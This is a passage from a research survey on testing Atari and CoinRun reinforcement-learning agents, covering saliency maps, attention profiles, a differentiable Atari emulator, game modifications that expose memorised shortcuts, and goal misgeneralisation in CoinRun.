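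Saliency can stay similar when behaviour changes because it measures how strongly the display affects the output, not what effect each displayed number has. Suppose the display makes the agent favour left by two points when it shows 100 and right by two points when it shows 200. Painting over the display removes a two-point preference in both cases, so the display could be equally salient in both, although the agent moves in opposite directions.

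On that narrower reading, the map correctly suggested that the agent depended on the displayed score, which a person playing Amidar can ignore. The agent played worse when the score changed, but the experiment does not establish how the agent uses it. If the agent looks up its next move from the score, its path should depart from the usual one soon after the score changes, and showing it the score from an earlier point in the game should make it repeat the moves it usually makes there. Comparing paths would test this directly, whereas total reward combines the effect of a wrong turn with the effects of everything that follows from it.

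### Moving the enemies in Amidar

The third claim was that the agent has learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoids them. It was based on the observation that enemies seemed more salient when they were close to the player. Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames of normal play and correlated the saliency of each of the five enemies with its distance from the player. They then moved salient enemies closer or farther away and measured their saliency again. If the claim is right, saliency should correlate negatively with distance in both cases.

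| Enemy | Object saliency, normal play | Object saliency, enemy moved | Blurring, normal play | Blurring, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

Atrey and colleagues write that saliency and distance are clearly uncorrelated in normal play, but their object-saliency correlations for enemies 3 and 4 are statistically significant and have opposite signs. The correlation of −0.298 printed for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.030, since a correlation that strong over 1,000 frames does not fit the reported p-value of 0.35. With blurring, all five enemies were significantly more salient when they were closer.

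The viewers' impression therefore had some basis, at least for maps made by blurring. But the correlations mostly disappeared when the experimenters controlled the distance. None of the five was distinguishable from zero with object saliency, and only enemy 1 still showed a weak effect with blurring (p = 0.01). Something that varies with distance in normal play, such as the player's position on the board, may have produced the earlier correlations.

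These results make a stronger case for using interventions than finding no correlation at all would have, because a researcher who checked the blurring maps only against recorded play would have found support for the claim for every enemy.

However, the tests of enemies 2 to 5 could have missed a weak effect, because the printed p-values imply that each test used only somewhat more than 100 data points. For gradient saliency, the paper reports a correlation of zero with a p-value of zero for every moved enemy. A correlation of zero should have a p-value of one, so these entries look like missing results and cannot support the conclusion that distance has no effect.

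The experiment also did not measure whether the agent avoids enemies. An agent could dodge every nearby enemy even if the saliency maps did not mark them. To test that part of the claim, the experimenters would have had to place an enemy in the agent's path and record whether the agent turned away.

The three case studies justify the advice in the paper's title to use saliency maps for exploring and not for explaining. They support less strongly its broader claim that the maps "cannot be trusted to reflect causal relationships" between concepts and behaviour, because the studies seldom measured that behaviour.

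### Adding up saliency over objects

The strongest evidence that saliency can predict behaviour in a changed game comes from Beylier and colleagues. They measure what share of an agent's saliency falls on each type of object, average it over many frames rather than interpreting individual ones, and use the result to predict which changes will hurt the agent's performance.

Their attention profile applies LRP twice. For each frame x, a first pass shares out the network's output among the units of the last hidden layer, which gives each unit k a relevance R_k(x). The method keeps the smallest set S of units that covers at least 90% of the total. For each of these units, a second pass shares out the unit's own relevance among the pixels, and adding up the pixels of an object o gives R_o⁽ᵏ⁾(x). The profile is the average over all frames X:

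h(o) = (1/|X|) Σ_{x∈X} Σ_{k∈S} R_k(x) · R_o⁽ᵏ⁾(x).

Suppose two units have relevance 0.75 and 0.25. In one frame, the first unit's relevance falls 80% on the ball and 20% on the bricks, and the second unit's falls 10% on the ball and 90% on the bricks. The ball's total relevance is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625, and the bricks' is 0.375.

The researchers used 50 frames per game, each with all the objects present and none overlapping. The frames came from trained and untrained A2C agents and were the same for every agent compared. This makes the profiles comparable, but it also means a DQN's profile comes from positions that A2C agents reached. When the researchers instead generated new frames for each Breakout agent, the final profiles were similar.

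A profile supports simpler claims than those Atrey and colleagues tested. It can show that an agent depends on the bricks, but not that the agent has recognised a tunnel, which is an arrangement of missing bricks. It also cannot represent the distance to an enemy. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that their object labels may hide such relations.

The profile also depends on object size. In Pong, doubling the ball's size raised its share even before training. This bias is one reason to compare the same object across agents rather than different objects within one agent.

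### Recolouring the bricks

Beylier and colleagues trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a DQN variant that predicts the distribution of returns. All the agents used the same convolutional architecture. Early in training, before their scores improved noticeably, they all shifted attention from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and paddle. But by the end, the DQN and QR-DQN agents gave the bricks about 60% of their attention, compared with about 20% for the A2C and PPO agents.

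If the profiles are right, changing the bricks should affect DQN and QR-DQN far more than the others. The researchers changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward,

Δr = (r_changed − r_normal) / r_normal,

over ten episodes per agent. An agent whose reward falls from 400 to 20 has a Δr of −0.95. For DQN and QR-DQN, Δr approached −1, which is almost complete failure. For A2C and PPO it stayed near 0.

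As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels. This did not measurably affect any algorithm, so the failures were not a reaction to large changes on the screen in general. Poor play in the normal game doesn't explain the failures either. DQN finished training with only about 200 points, but QR-DQN was still fragile despite reaching about 400, similar to A2C and PPO.

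Both results belong in the top row of the two-by-two table. The profile correctly predicted that one pair of algorithms would fail and the other pair would keep playing well in a version of the game that none of the agents had trained on.

The comparison between algorithms doesn't isolate the effect of attention to bricks, because DQN and QR-DQN differ from A2C and PPO in other ways that might have caused the fragility. For example, only DQN and QR-DQN learn Q-values and use a replay buffer. Beylier and colleagues partly addressed this by varying the buffer size within one algorithm, from 100 stored steps to a million. With larger buffers, the bricks' share of attention rose from about 25% to about 60%, and DQN became less robust to recolouring at a similar level of performance. They suggest that a large buffer replays rare brick patterns many times. The effect on robustness was weaker for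 QR-DQN, and there were only three agents for each buffer size.

The experiment also doesn't show what the DQN agents use the bricks for. These agents see greyscale images, so recolouring changes the brightness of every brick. That could disturb all the units of the fully connected layer, including those that track the ball, without affecting the information about which bricks remain. Rearranging the bricks in their normal colours should also change the agents' play if they need that information, but should make little difference if they merely react badly to an unfamiliar brightness.

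The low share for A2C is relevant to the tunnel experiment because Atrey and colleagues also used an A2C agent. An agent that keeps scoring with recoloured bricks may rely little on where the gaps are. This makes it more plausible that their agent never had a general concept of a tunnel, though the two groups trained their agents separately and with different settings.

### Two balls and moving buttons

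For their second test, Beylier and colleagues built two versions of Pong with two balls. In both, the first ball is scored as usual, so the agent gains a point when that ball gets past the opponent and loses one when the agent misses it. In the distractor version, the second ball earns nothing. In the dual version, the agent gains a point each time it hits the second ball and loses one each time it misses.

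Agents trained on the distractor version gave more attention to the first ball, and those trained on the dual version gave more to the second. Twenty agents per version then played 100 trials each, in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball they gave more attention. Distractor agents went for the worthless ball in some trials, in line with the attention they still gave it.

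This links attention to an observable choice and not just to a score, as Atrey and colleagues' template requires. But the test is not demanding, because anyone who knew the rewards might have guessed that dual agents would prefer the ball that gives a reward for every hit. The situation was also familiar from training, where the two balls start from the middle in opposite vertical directions and force the agent to choose. And the two versions differ in more than reward, since the second ball passes through the opponent's paddle only in the dual version.

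The researchers also trained new agents with the colours of the balls swapped, according to their appendix, then measured attention again and report that the agents' preferences did not change. This shows that the colours did not determine which ball the agents learned to attend to. Because these agents were trained with the swapped colours, the result doesn't show whether an agent would keep choosing the same ball if the colours changed after training, which would have been an out-of-sample test.

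The third experiment used a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. A display showed a colour, and a PPO agent had to press the button of that colour within four seconds. The agent received images and proprioceptive input (the state of its own joints and muscles), and relied more on the proprioceptive input. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agent had learned fixed movements, because the buttons never moved and it did not need to look at them.

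The researchers trained ten new agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 centimetres, and compared them with ten agents trained on fixed buttons. The agents with moving buttons gave significantly more attention to the image of the buttons (p = 0.009). Gradient saliency showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant at the researchers' threshold of 0.01.

The large difference in performance makes this result hard to interpret. Agents with moving buttons scored −4.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 12.0, compared with 76.4 for agents with fixed buttons. Most of the agents with moving buttons had evidently not mastered the task. Their attention may differ because they needed to see the buttons, or because they were at an earlier stage of learning. In the other experiments, attention changed throughout training.

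The comparison also involves two sets of agents, each measured after training on its own version of the task, so it doesn't show what the original agents would do in a new situation. To find out, an experimenter could take an agent trained on fixed buttons and move the buttons just before a trial. If the explanation is right and the agent has learned fixed movements, its finger should land where the button used to be, and it should fail the trial.

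### A console with known wiring

In all these experiments, researchers can check what an agent does but have no independent knowledge of how its network produces that behaviour. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) propose developing explanation methods on a system whose mechanism is complex but completely known, the Atari 2600 console. They rebuilt the console as two separate emulators, both of which exactly reproduce the reference emulator's memory and screen on 64 games.

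This emulator, unlike ordinary ones, lets gradients pass through the processor, the memory and the graphics chip. It computes a memory read, for example, as the dot product of the stored bytes and a vector with a one at the chosen address. If the memory holds (5, 9, 2) and the program reads the middle byte, the result is (0, 1, 0) · (5, 9, 2) = 9. The value is exact, and the gradient with respect to the memory is (0, 1, 0), which correctly identifies the byte responsible.

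Operations that jump between whole numbers have no useful gradient. For these, the emulator computes the exact result but uses the gradient of a smooth approximation:

output = soft + stop(hard − soft).

The "stop" function returns its input unchanged but blocks gradients. In the output, the two soft terms cancel and leave the exact hard value. The gradient comes only from the first soft term, so Maier and colleagues call it a surrogate gradient.

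One test used the joystick in Space Invaders, which moves the player's cannon left and right. The cannon's position on the screen is a whole number, so the plain gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero everywhere. A saliency map based on that gradient would wrongly show that the joystick has no effect on the screen. When a smooth interpolation replaced the jump in position, the entire gradient for "right" fell on the cannon. In the reverse direction, the gradient of moving right was +35.7 for pushing the joystick right, −35.7 for pushing it left and 0 for up and down.

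Here the attribution method clearly gave a wrong result, since the system's true mechanism is known. The researchers were able to repair the method because they knew which step blocked the gradient. With a trained network, nobody could tell in advance whether a dark region meant that the input was irrelevant or that the method had failed.

The console could also help to connect saliency with facts about the game. If m is the byte that stores the ball's position, the chain rule gives

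∂Q/∂m = Σ_p (∂Q/∂p) · (∂p/∂m),

summed over all pixels p. This would estimate how a Q-value responds to the ball's position instead of to the brightness of individual pixels, and an experimenter could check the estimate by moving the ball. The known wiring covers only the factor ∂p/∂m, the step from the game's memory to the screen. The factor ∂Q/∂p still comes from the trained network, for which the console provides no ground truth. Maier and colleagues have not yet studied a learned agent or used the console to rank explanation methods.

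## Testing whether the learned features generalise

Annasamy and Sycara suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, largely because of the images they had decoded from memory keys. A network that has learned how Ms. Pac-Man relates to the pellets and ghosts around her should handle new arrangements of them, whereas a network whose features are tied to particular training screens should fail. They therefore tested the interpretable DQN in a few situations not included in its training.

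### A pellet beside the usual route

In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers added a pellet next to a route that the agent had followed in training. The agent left it uneaten and repeated its training moves. In Space Invaders, the agent had a habit of shooting from the far left, which cleared a triangular formation of aliens and took it to the next level. When the triangle was upside down, the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear the aliens.

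The software did not give access to the game's internal state, so a person had to play the game into the required positions, which makes them off-policy states. In both cases, the memorisation hypothesis correctly predicted what the agent would do, not just that it would score badly.

Annasamy and Sycara draw a much broader conclusion. They call the features "extremely shallow" in the abstract and later write that after 10 million frames the agent does not know how Ms. Pac-Man relates in general to pellets or ghosts. Their evidence is one example from each game and a few more from Ms. Pac-Man, with no count of how often the agent failed. A failure in one randomly chosen state would rule out only failure rates below 5% (at 95% confidence), while twenty failures in twenty random states would rule out rates below 86%. Because Annasamy and Sycara designed their states to expose memorisation,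 their examples do not establish even the 5% bound.

They also show a double DQN failing in one Ms. Pac-Man state, which suggests that the key-value memory is not the cause. But they don't show any agent or person succeeding in these states. The inverted triangle may be harder to clear, or the agent may also often fail with the usual triangle when it takes over from a human player.

The agent may have ignored the pellet for several reasons. The researchers infer from its sharply peaked attention that the embedding probably did not encode the pellet. However, peaked attention only means that the network put most of its weight on one return, and the embedding could encode the pellet without the keys responding to it. Comparing the embeddings of two frames that differ only in the pellet would show whether the network encodes it. The memory's ceiling of 25 could also be responsible. If the agent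 already values its usual move at 25, it can't give a higher value to a detour that earns ten more points, however good its features are.

Annasamy and Sycara expect shallow features because training rewards a network for accurate Q-values in the states it visits. If details of those particular screens are enough to predict the values, training does not push the network to represent relations between objects. This reasoning extends beyond their examples to any agent with narrow experience, and it implies that broader experience should help.

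### Reachable and unreachable boards in Amidar

Witty and colleagues tested agents on far more states, using their own version of Amidar that lets an experimenter move the player and enemies and fill any of the board's 88 line segments. The five enemies follow a fixed timetable, as in the original game, so an agent that always makes the same moves always meets them at the same places. They trained the agent, a double DQN with two other standard improvements, until its reward stopped rising.

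For the off-policy states, the agent either took 10 or 20 random actions after 100 to 900 steps of play, or took over a game from a differently trained agent or a person. Four people played 30 games each, and the researchers took nine positions from each of 75 long stretches of play. For the unreachable states, they edited the board before the game began. They also trained a separate agent on each kind of edited board to measure how much reward an agent could learn to collect there. The table gives these agents' reward as a percentage of the baseline.

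| Change to the board | Reward of an agent trained on such boards |
|---|---|
| One vertical segment added | 94% |
| Player starts at a random place | 90% |
| One to four segments already filled | 77% |
| One enemy moved 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |

Editing the board is the stricter test because it can create states that the agent could never reach in normal play. Witty and colleagues point out that, in a small enough game, an agent with a simple lookup table could visit every reachable state and then play perfectly from all of them without generalising. The table would have no entry for an unreachable state.

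The agent trained on the normal game did worst when segments were already filled or the player started somewhere new. In one example, filling a single segment cut its reward by an order of magnitude, even though this put it slightly closer to finishing the level. Such boards aren't hard enough to explain a loss of that size, since agents trained on them collected 77% of the baseline reward. Removing enemies should make the board safer, but even agents trained without those enemies collected little reward, so a low score on that test is almost no evidence about generalisation.

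Witty and colleagues also measured the value error, v̂(s) − v_π(s), which is the return the agent forecasts in a state minus the return it then collects. This measure is useful in states where no agent could score well, because an agent that correctly forecasts a low return has a small error. In normal play, the errors were small and centred on zero. In both kinds of unfamiliar state, the agent overestimated its return. The errors were larger in the unreachable states, and the agent overestimated most where it collected least. A user therefore can't tell from a high Q-value or a confident attention map whether an agent can handle its situation.

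After the two most damaging edits to the board, the agent mostly stood still and often lost the game without completing one segment. Annasamy and Sycara's agents instead kept repeating their old moves. Explaining the failures as memorisation of a route would have predicted the repeated moves but not the standing still, although all of these agents failed to generalise.

To find the cause, Witty and colleagues measured how far the network's last-layer activations on each edited board lay from those on training states. The distances were greatest for the changes that harmed the agent's performance most, and they conclude that the agent does not recognise these boards. This fits a network that stores familiar boards as wholes and produces more or less arbitrary Q-values for anything far from them, which could make the agent stand still.

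### Broader experience, smaller networks and regularisation

The same researchers then varied the training to see what would improve generalisation. An agent that began each training game with 50 random actions collected almost twice as much reward as the baseline from human starts and on all the edited boards. When an enemy had been moved, it performed almost as well as an agent trained specifically for that change. Halving the fully connected layers also helped, and removing the last convolutional layer helped less. Agents trained until the reward stopped rising generalised slightly worse than agents whose training stopped earlier.

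An agent can play better in unfamiliar states without having learned better features. Witty and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of their agents and retrained only the later layers on a version of Amidar where the enemies move by a different rule. If random starts had taught the convolutional layers more general features, the agents trained from random starts should have adapted best, but they did not do so consistently. The improvement may have come from the later layers, which had learned sensible responses to a wider range of screens.

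*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), reports similar results for simple mazes. According to Annasamy and Sycara, agents trained on too few mazes tended to repeat their old paths in mazes they had never seen. Agents could also fit random rewards, which have no rule to learn, so they must have memorised where the rewards were. Good training scores can therefore come from either learning a rule or memorising, and Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping training and test levels strictly separate.

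A smaller network has less room for such a list. Shrinking it is a crude form of regularisation, which means restricting a model so that it doesn't fit its training data too closely. Farebrother and colleagues, who tested agents on the alternative modes of Atari cartridges, studied whether regularisation helps DQN generalise. One common form, L2 regularisation, adds the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a small constant, to the loss.

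Regularisation can weaken a shortcut without removing it, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a Pong agent computes where to put its paddle as w₁ × (height of the ball) + w₂ × (height of the opponent's paddle), and the two heights are always equal in training. Any weights that add up to one are then equally accurate. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, relying on the opponent alone (weights of 0 and 1) gives a penalty of 1, while weighting both equally gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the penalty favours equal weights. If the opponent later stops following the ball, the agent with equal weights makes half the error of the agent that relies on the opponent alone. Some error remains because the training data give no way to tell which of the two cues is the real one.

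### Making the game easier

Making a game easier tests generalisation more clearly than making it harder. A sound strategy should score at least as well in the easier version, so an agent that does worse must depend on something that the change affected and the task did not require. People can play both versions to check that the new one is easier. A lower score in a harder game is ambiguous, because a change such as blocking a corridor in Ms. Pac-Man would lower the scores of both an agent that navigates well and one that has memorised a route.

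In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) created 50 such variations, some easier and some not, for 16 Atari games. They did not have the games' source code, so their software overwrites the bytes of the console's memory that hold an object's colour, position or speed. Finding the right bytes takes some investigation. For example, Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two bytes, and changing one of them has no effect because the game restores it at the next step.

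They trained PPO agents for 10 million frames and averaged the results over three random seeds. At least three people also played each game, practising on the original version before playing both versions. The table gives the average scores.

| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, changed game | PPO trained on the change | People, original | People, changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stops after hitting the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
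| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Freeway, cars move in step | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Frostbite, ice stays still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
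| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |

PPO's score fell in all nine cases, while people's scores rose in every case except Boxing, where losing an arm is a handicap. Delfosse and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents generalise badly. The third column of scores supports this interpretation more strongly in some rows than in others.

In Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, agents trained on the changed version did about as well as the original agents did in the original game. PPO could therefore learn the changed versions, and the original agents failed because of what they had learned. The researchers conclude that the agent in the new maze was following a remembered pattern and had not learned to navigate. The score rules out a general ability to navigate, but we would need a recording of the agent's path to show that it was still trying to follow its old route.

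Kangaroo and Donkey Kong provide the weakest evidence of shortcuts, although they look like the worst failures. PPO scored zero even when it trained on the changed version. People scored by reaching the top of the level, which the agents had never done and so had never been rewarded for. The original agents must have scored some other way, probably from the enemies and barrels that the researchers removed. In that case, their scores would fall to zero even if they responded sensibly to the new screen. A simplification can show that an agent relies on shortcuts only if it leaves the agent's source of reward in place.

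The human scores are good enough to show that a version of a game is not much harder for people, but not to rank agents against people. The averages come from very few players, whose scores vary widely. In Ms. Pac-Man, the standard deviation of the human scores is over 80% of the mean. This matters in Freeway, where the PPO agents lost a third of their score when the cars moved in step and ended only slightly below people.

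### Following the opponent in Pong

The change to Pong tests whether the agent relies on the ball. In the ordinary game, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can steer by either. Delfosse and colleagues describe earlier work which found that the agents followed the opponent's paddle. When the researchers hid the opponent, or made it stop after each return, the agents could no longer catch the ball. Saliency maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so an observer would probably conclude instead that the agent watches the ball, returns it and aims past the opponent.

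The maps correctly showed that the opponent's paddle affected the output. But an agent that watched the ball and aimed past the opponent and one that copied the opponent would produce similar maps. The two would behave differently only when the opponent's paddle stopped following the ball, which it never did for long in training.

In the changed game, the opponent stays where it last hit the ball until the agent returns it. Every object looks the same as before, and only the relation between the ball and the opponent is new. PPO's score fell from 16.0 to −12.6, on a scale from 21 to −21. Other tests changed the game's appearance instead. Recoloured bricks ruined the performance of Beylier and colleagues' DQN agents, while Tang and colleagues' patch-selecting agents could ignore altered backgrounds.

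That is strong evidence that the agent needs the opponent to keep moving. It doesn't confirm that the agent copies the opponent, because the score would also be low if the unfamiliar combination of positions merely confused the network. Recording the agent's paddle as the ball approaches would help distinguish the two explanations. If the agent copies the opponent, its paddle should settle near the height at which the opponent stopped. If the network is confused, the paddle should move erratically or not at all, as Witty and colleagues' agent did.

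People averaged −12.2 in the changed game, almost the same as the PPO agents. But people had also lost heavily in the ordinary game, so the change made little difference to them. The agents' score fell by 28.6 points, which reveals their shortcut. Their score in the changed game alone would suggest that they play about as well as people.

### More people and more algorithms

A year later, a larger study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025), took agents trained with several algorithms and tested them on simplified versions of 15 games. The preprint's web page (Delfosse and Blüml, 2025) gives two examples of simple tasks in which agents fail: crossing a road on which no cars are driving, and catching the ball in Pong when the opponent is easier to beat.

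The comparison with people is much better than in the first study. It uses 128 of the 160 people who completed the experiment, although the paper also gives the number as 134. People avoided the agents' large drops in score. However, everyone played the original game first, so practice may have raised their scores in the simplified one. The agents could not benefit from practice because their weights stayed fixed during the test. Having half the participants start with the simplified version, or having a separate group play the original twice, would show how much practice contributed.

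Practice is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A person who can cross a road full of moving cars does not need practice to cross it when the cars have stopped. The order of play matters more for claims about how much people improve than for the claim that they keep their ability.

IMPALA, an actor-critic algorithm that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once, had an average score above the human level but lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. Both results are possible because an agent that starts at ten times the human score and loses 60% of it still scores four times as much as a person. The title's comparison with human intelligence therefore depends on whether one compares scores or the share of ability retained. IMPALA retained a smaller share than people did, but it did not necessarily play worse.

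IMPALA also kept most of its Pong score, which fell from 9 to 6, so it can't have depended on the opponent's movement as heavily as the PPO agents in the first study did. A researcher who finds that one agent copies the opponent therefore can't assume that another does, even in the same game.

Agents that received a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels lost less performance. This suggests that part of the fragility comes from the features the convolutional layers extract. An agent given the list doesn't have to find the ball among the pixels, and a change of colour can't affect it if the list leaves colour out. But these agents still lost some performance, and the Pong example shows how that could happen. The list gives the height of the ball and the height of the opponent's paddle as separate numbers. If the two rise and fall together throughout training, an agent can still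 learn to rely on the paddle's height instead of the ball's.

The finding has already become a standard motivation for new tools. *JAXtari* (2026) cites the study, along with that of Farebrother and colleagues, for the claim that agents often fail completely when a task is trivially simplified or looks different. It provides fast Atari environments that expose each game's logic, objects and drawing routines, so that researchers can make such changes more easily. A citation does not replicate the experiment, however, so the finding still covers only agents that learned single Atari games from scratch, in versions that never varied. It does not establish that all agents trained by deep reinforcement learning rely on shortcuts, and the obvious place to look for exceptions is among agents whose training did vary.

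### Coins at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game designed to test generalisation. The player starts at the far left of a level and has 1,000 steps to collect a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on one set and test it on another. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the generator picks one of three difficulty settings, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear.

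Agents learn to handle new levels if they train on enough different ones. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) reports, from earlier work on the game, that standard algorithms performed poorly on new levels unless they had trained on thousands of levels. An agent trained on only a few dozen could tell them apart by incidental details and remember what to do in each.

In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, even with an unlimited supply of levels. According to Delfosse and colleagues, Langosco and colleagues (2022) found that agents trained on the game had learned to run to the end of the level instead of going to the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one during training but no longer does.

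The usual test on new levels can't detect this. *Network Randomization* (2019), for example, proposes training on randomised versions of the input image so that agents ignore superficial differences in appearance. It measures success as coins collected divided by levels played, which is a fair measure of whether an agent can get through unfamiliar levels. But an agent that heads for the coin and one that heads for the right-hand end collect the same coins and could both score 100%, so the coin has to be moved to tell them apart.

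Moving the coin also lets us test an agent's skill separately from an explanation of its behaviour. Suppose a saliency map lights up around the coin, and an observer concludes that the agent is seeking it. In a new level with the coin in its usual place, the agent collects it, which seems to confirm the explanation. In another new level, the coin is on a high ledge halfway along. The agent clears every obstacle, passes below the ledge and reaches the end. Its jumping skill has generalised to the new level, but the observer's explanation of where it was going was wrong.

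More levels of the same kind would not have helped. Running right collects the coin in every one of them, so an agent that looks for the coin earns no more than one that just runs right. Moving the coin in a few levels would change little. If it were elsewhere in 20 of 1,000 levels, an agent that always ran right would still succeed in 98%. Variation removes a shortcut only if it makes the shortcut fail often enough to affect training. The random starts in Amidar helped in this way, because a memorised opening no longer led to familiar positions.

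Looking for what all the training levels have in common does not help either. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* tests a method that changes a weight only when data from different levels would move it in the same direction. The researchers first trained an expert agent on the full range of CoinRun levels. They then trained networks to imitate it, using 1,000 states from each of 64 levels, and tested them on 2,000 levels. The method brought the imitators closer to the expert on the test levels, which supports the idea that it filters out details peculiar to single levels. But it would keep "go right", because going right is correct in every level.

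### Whether diverse training makes features interpretable

Hilton and colleagues proposed in 2020 that diversity also affects how well people can understand a network, because interpretable features appear when the training levels are diverse. If they are right, the difficulty of explaining Atari agents may come less from saliency maps or decoders than from training each agent on one unchanging game.

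A plausible mechanism is that the number of training levels affects which features are useful. A network trained on ten levels can identify each by an accidental pattern, such as the shape of one corner of the background, and attach a response to it. A person would see no meaning in such a feature, because it has none outside that level. With ten thousand levels, accidental patterns are of little use, and the network does better with features that recur, such as ledges, gaps and enemies, which people can also name.

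To test the hypothesis, one would train agents that differ only in their number of training levels, say 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and ask people to describe what selected features respond to, without telling them which agent each feature came from. One would then check whether the descriptions predict the features' responses on levels used neither to train the agents nor to write the descriptions. This check matters because people readily see patterns in pictures, and a feature that seems to detect enemies on the training levels may instead respond to something that appears beside them.

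Evidence from other agents is less direct and mixed. Bush and colleagues probed a Sokoban agent trained on 900,000 levels and found its plans easy to read, as the hypothesis predicts. But the agent has separate activations for each square, which would make it easier to interpret however it was trained, and the researchers did not compare it with an agent trained on a few levels.

The survival game Crafter also gives an agent varied experience, because it generates a new world for every game. Yet Eaton and colleagues could interpret few of their Crafter agent's codes. This counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which variety alone is enough to produce interpretable codes, although their method of linking codes to the screen may partly explain the result.

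Interpretable features would still not be enough to establish what an agent is trying to do, because the policy may not use them. A CoinRun network could contain a feature that responds to coins wherever they are, while its policy sends the player to the right-hand end of the level. A researcher could test for this by moving the coin and seeing where the agent goes, then switching off the coin feature in ordinary levels and seeing whether the agent's route changes.
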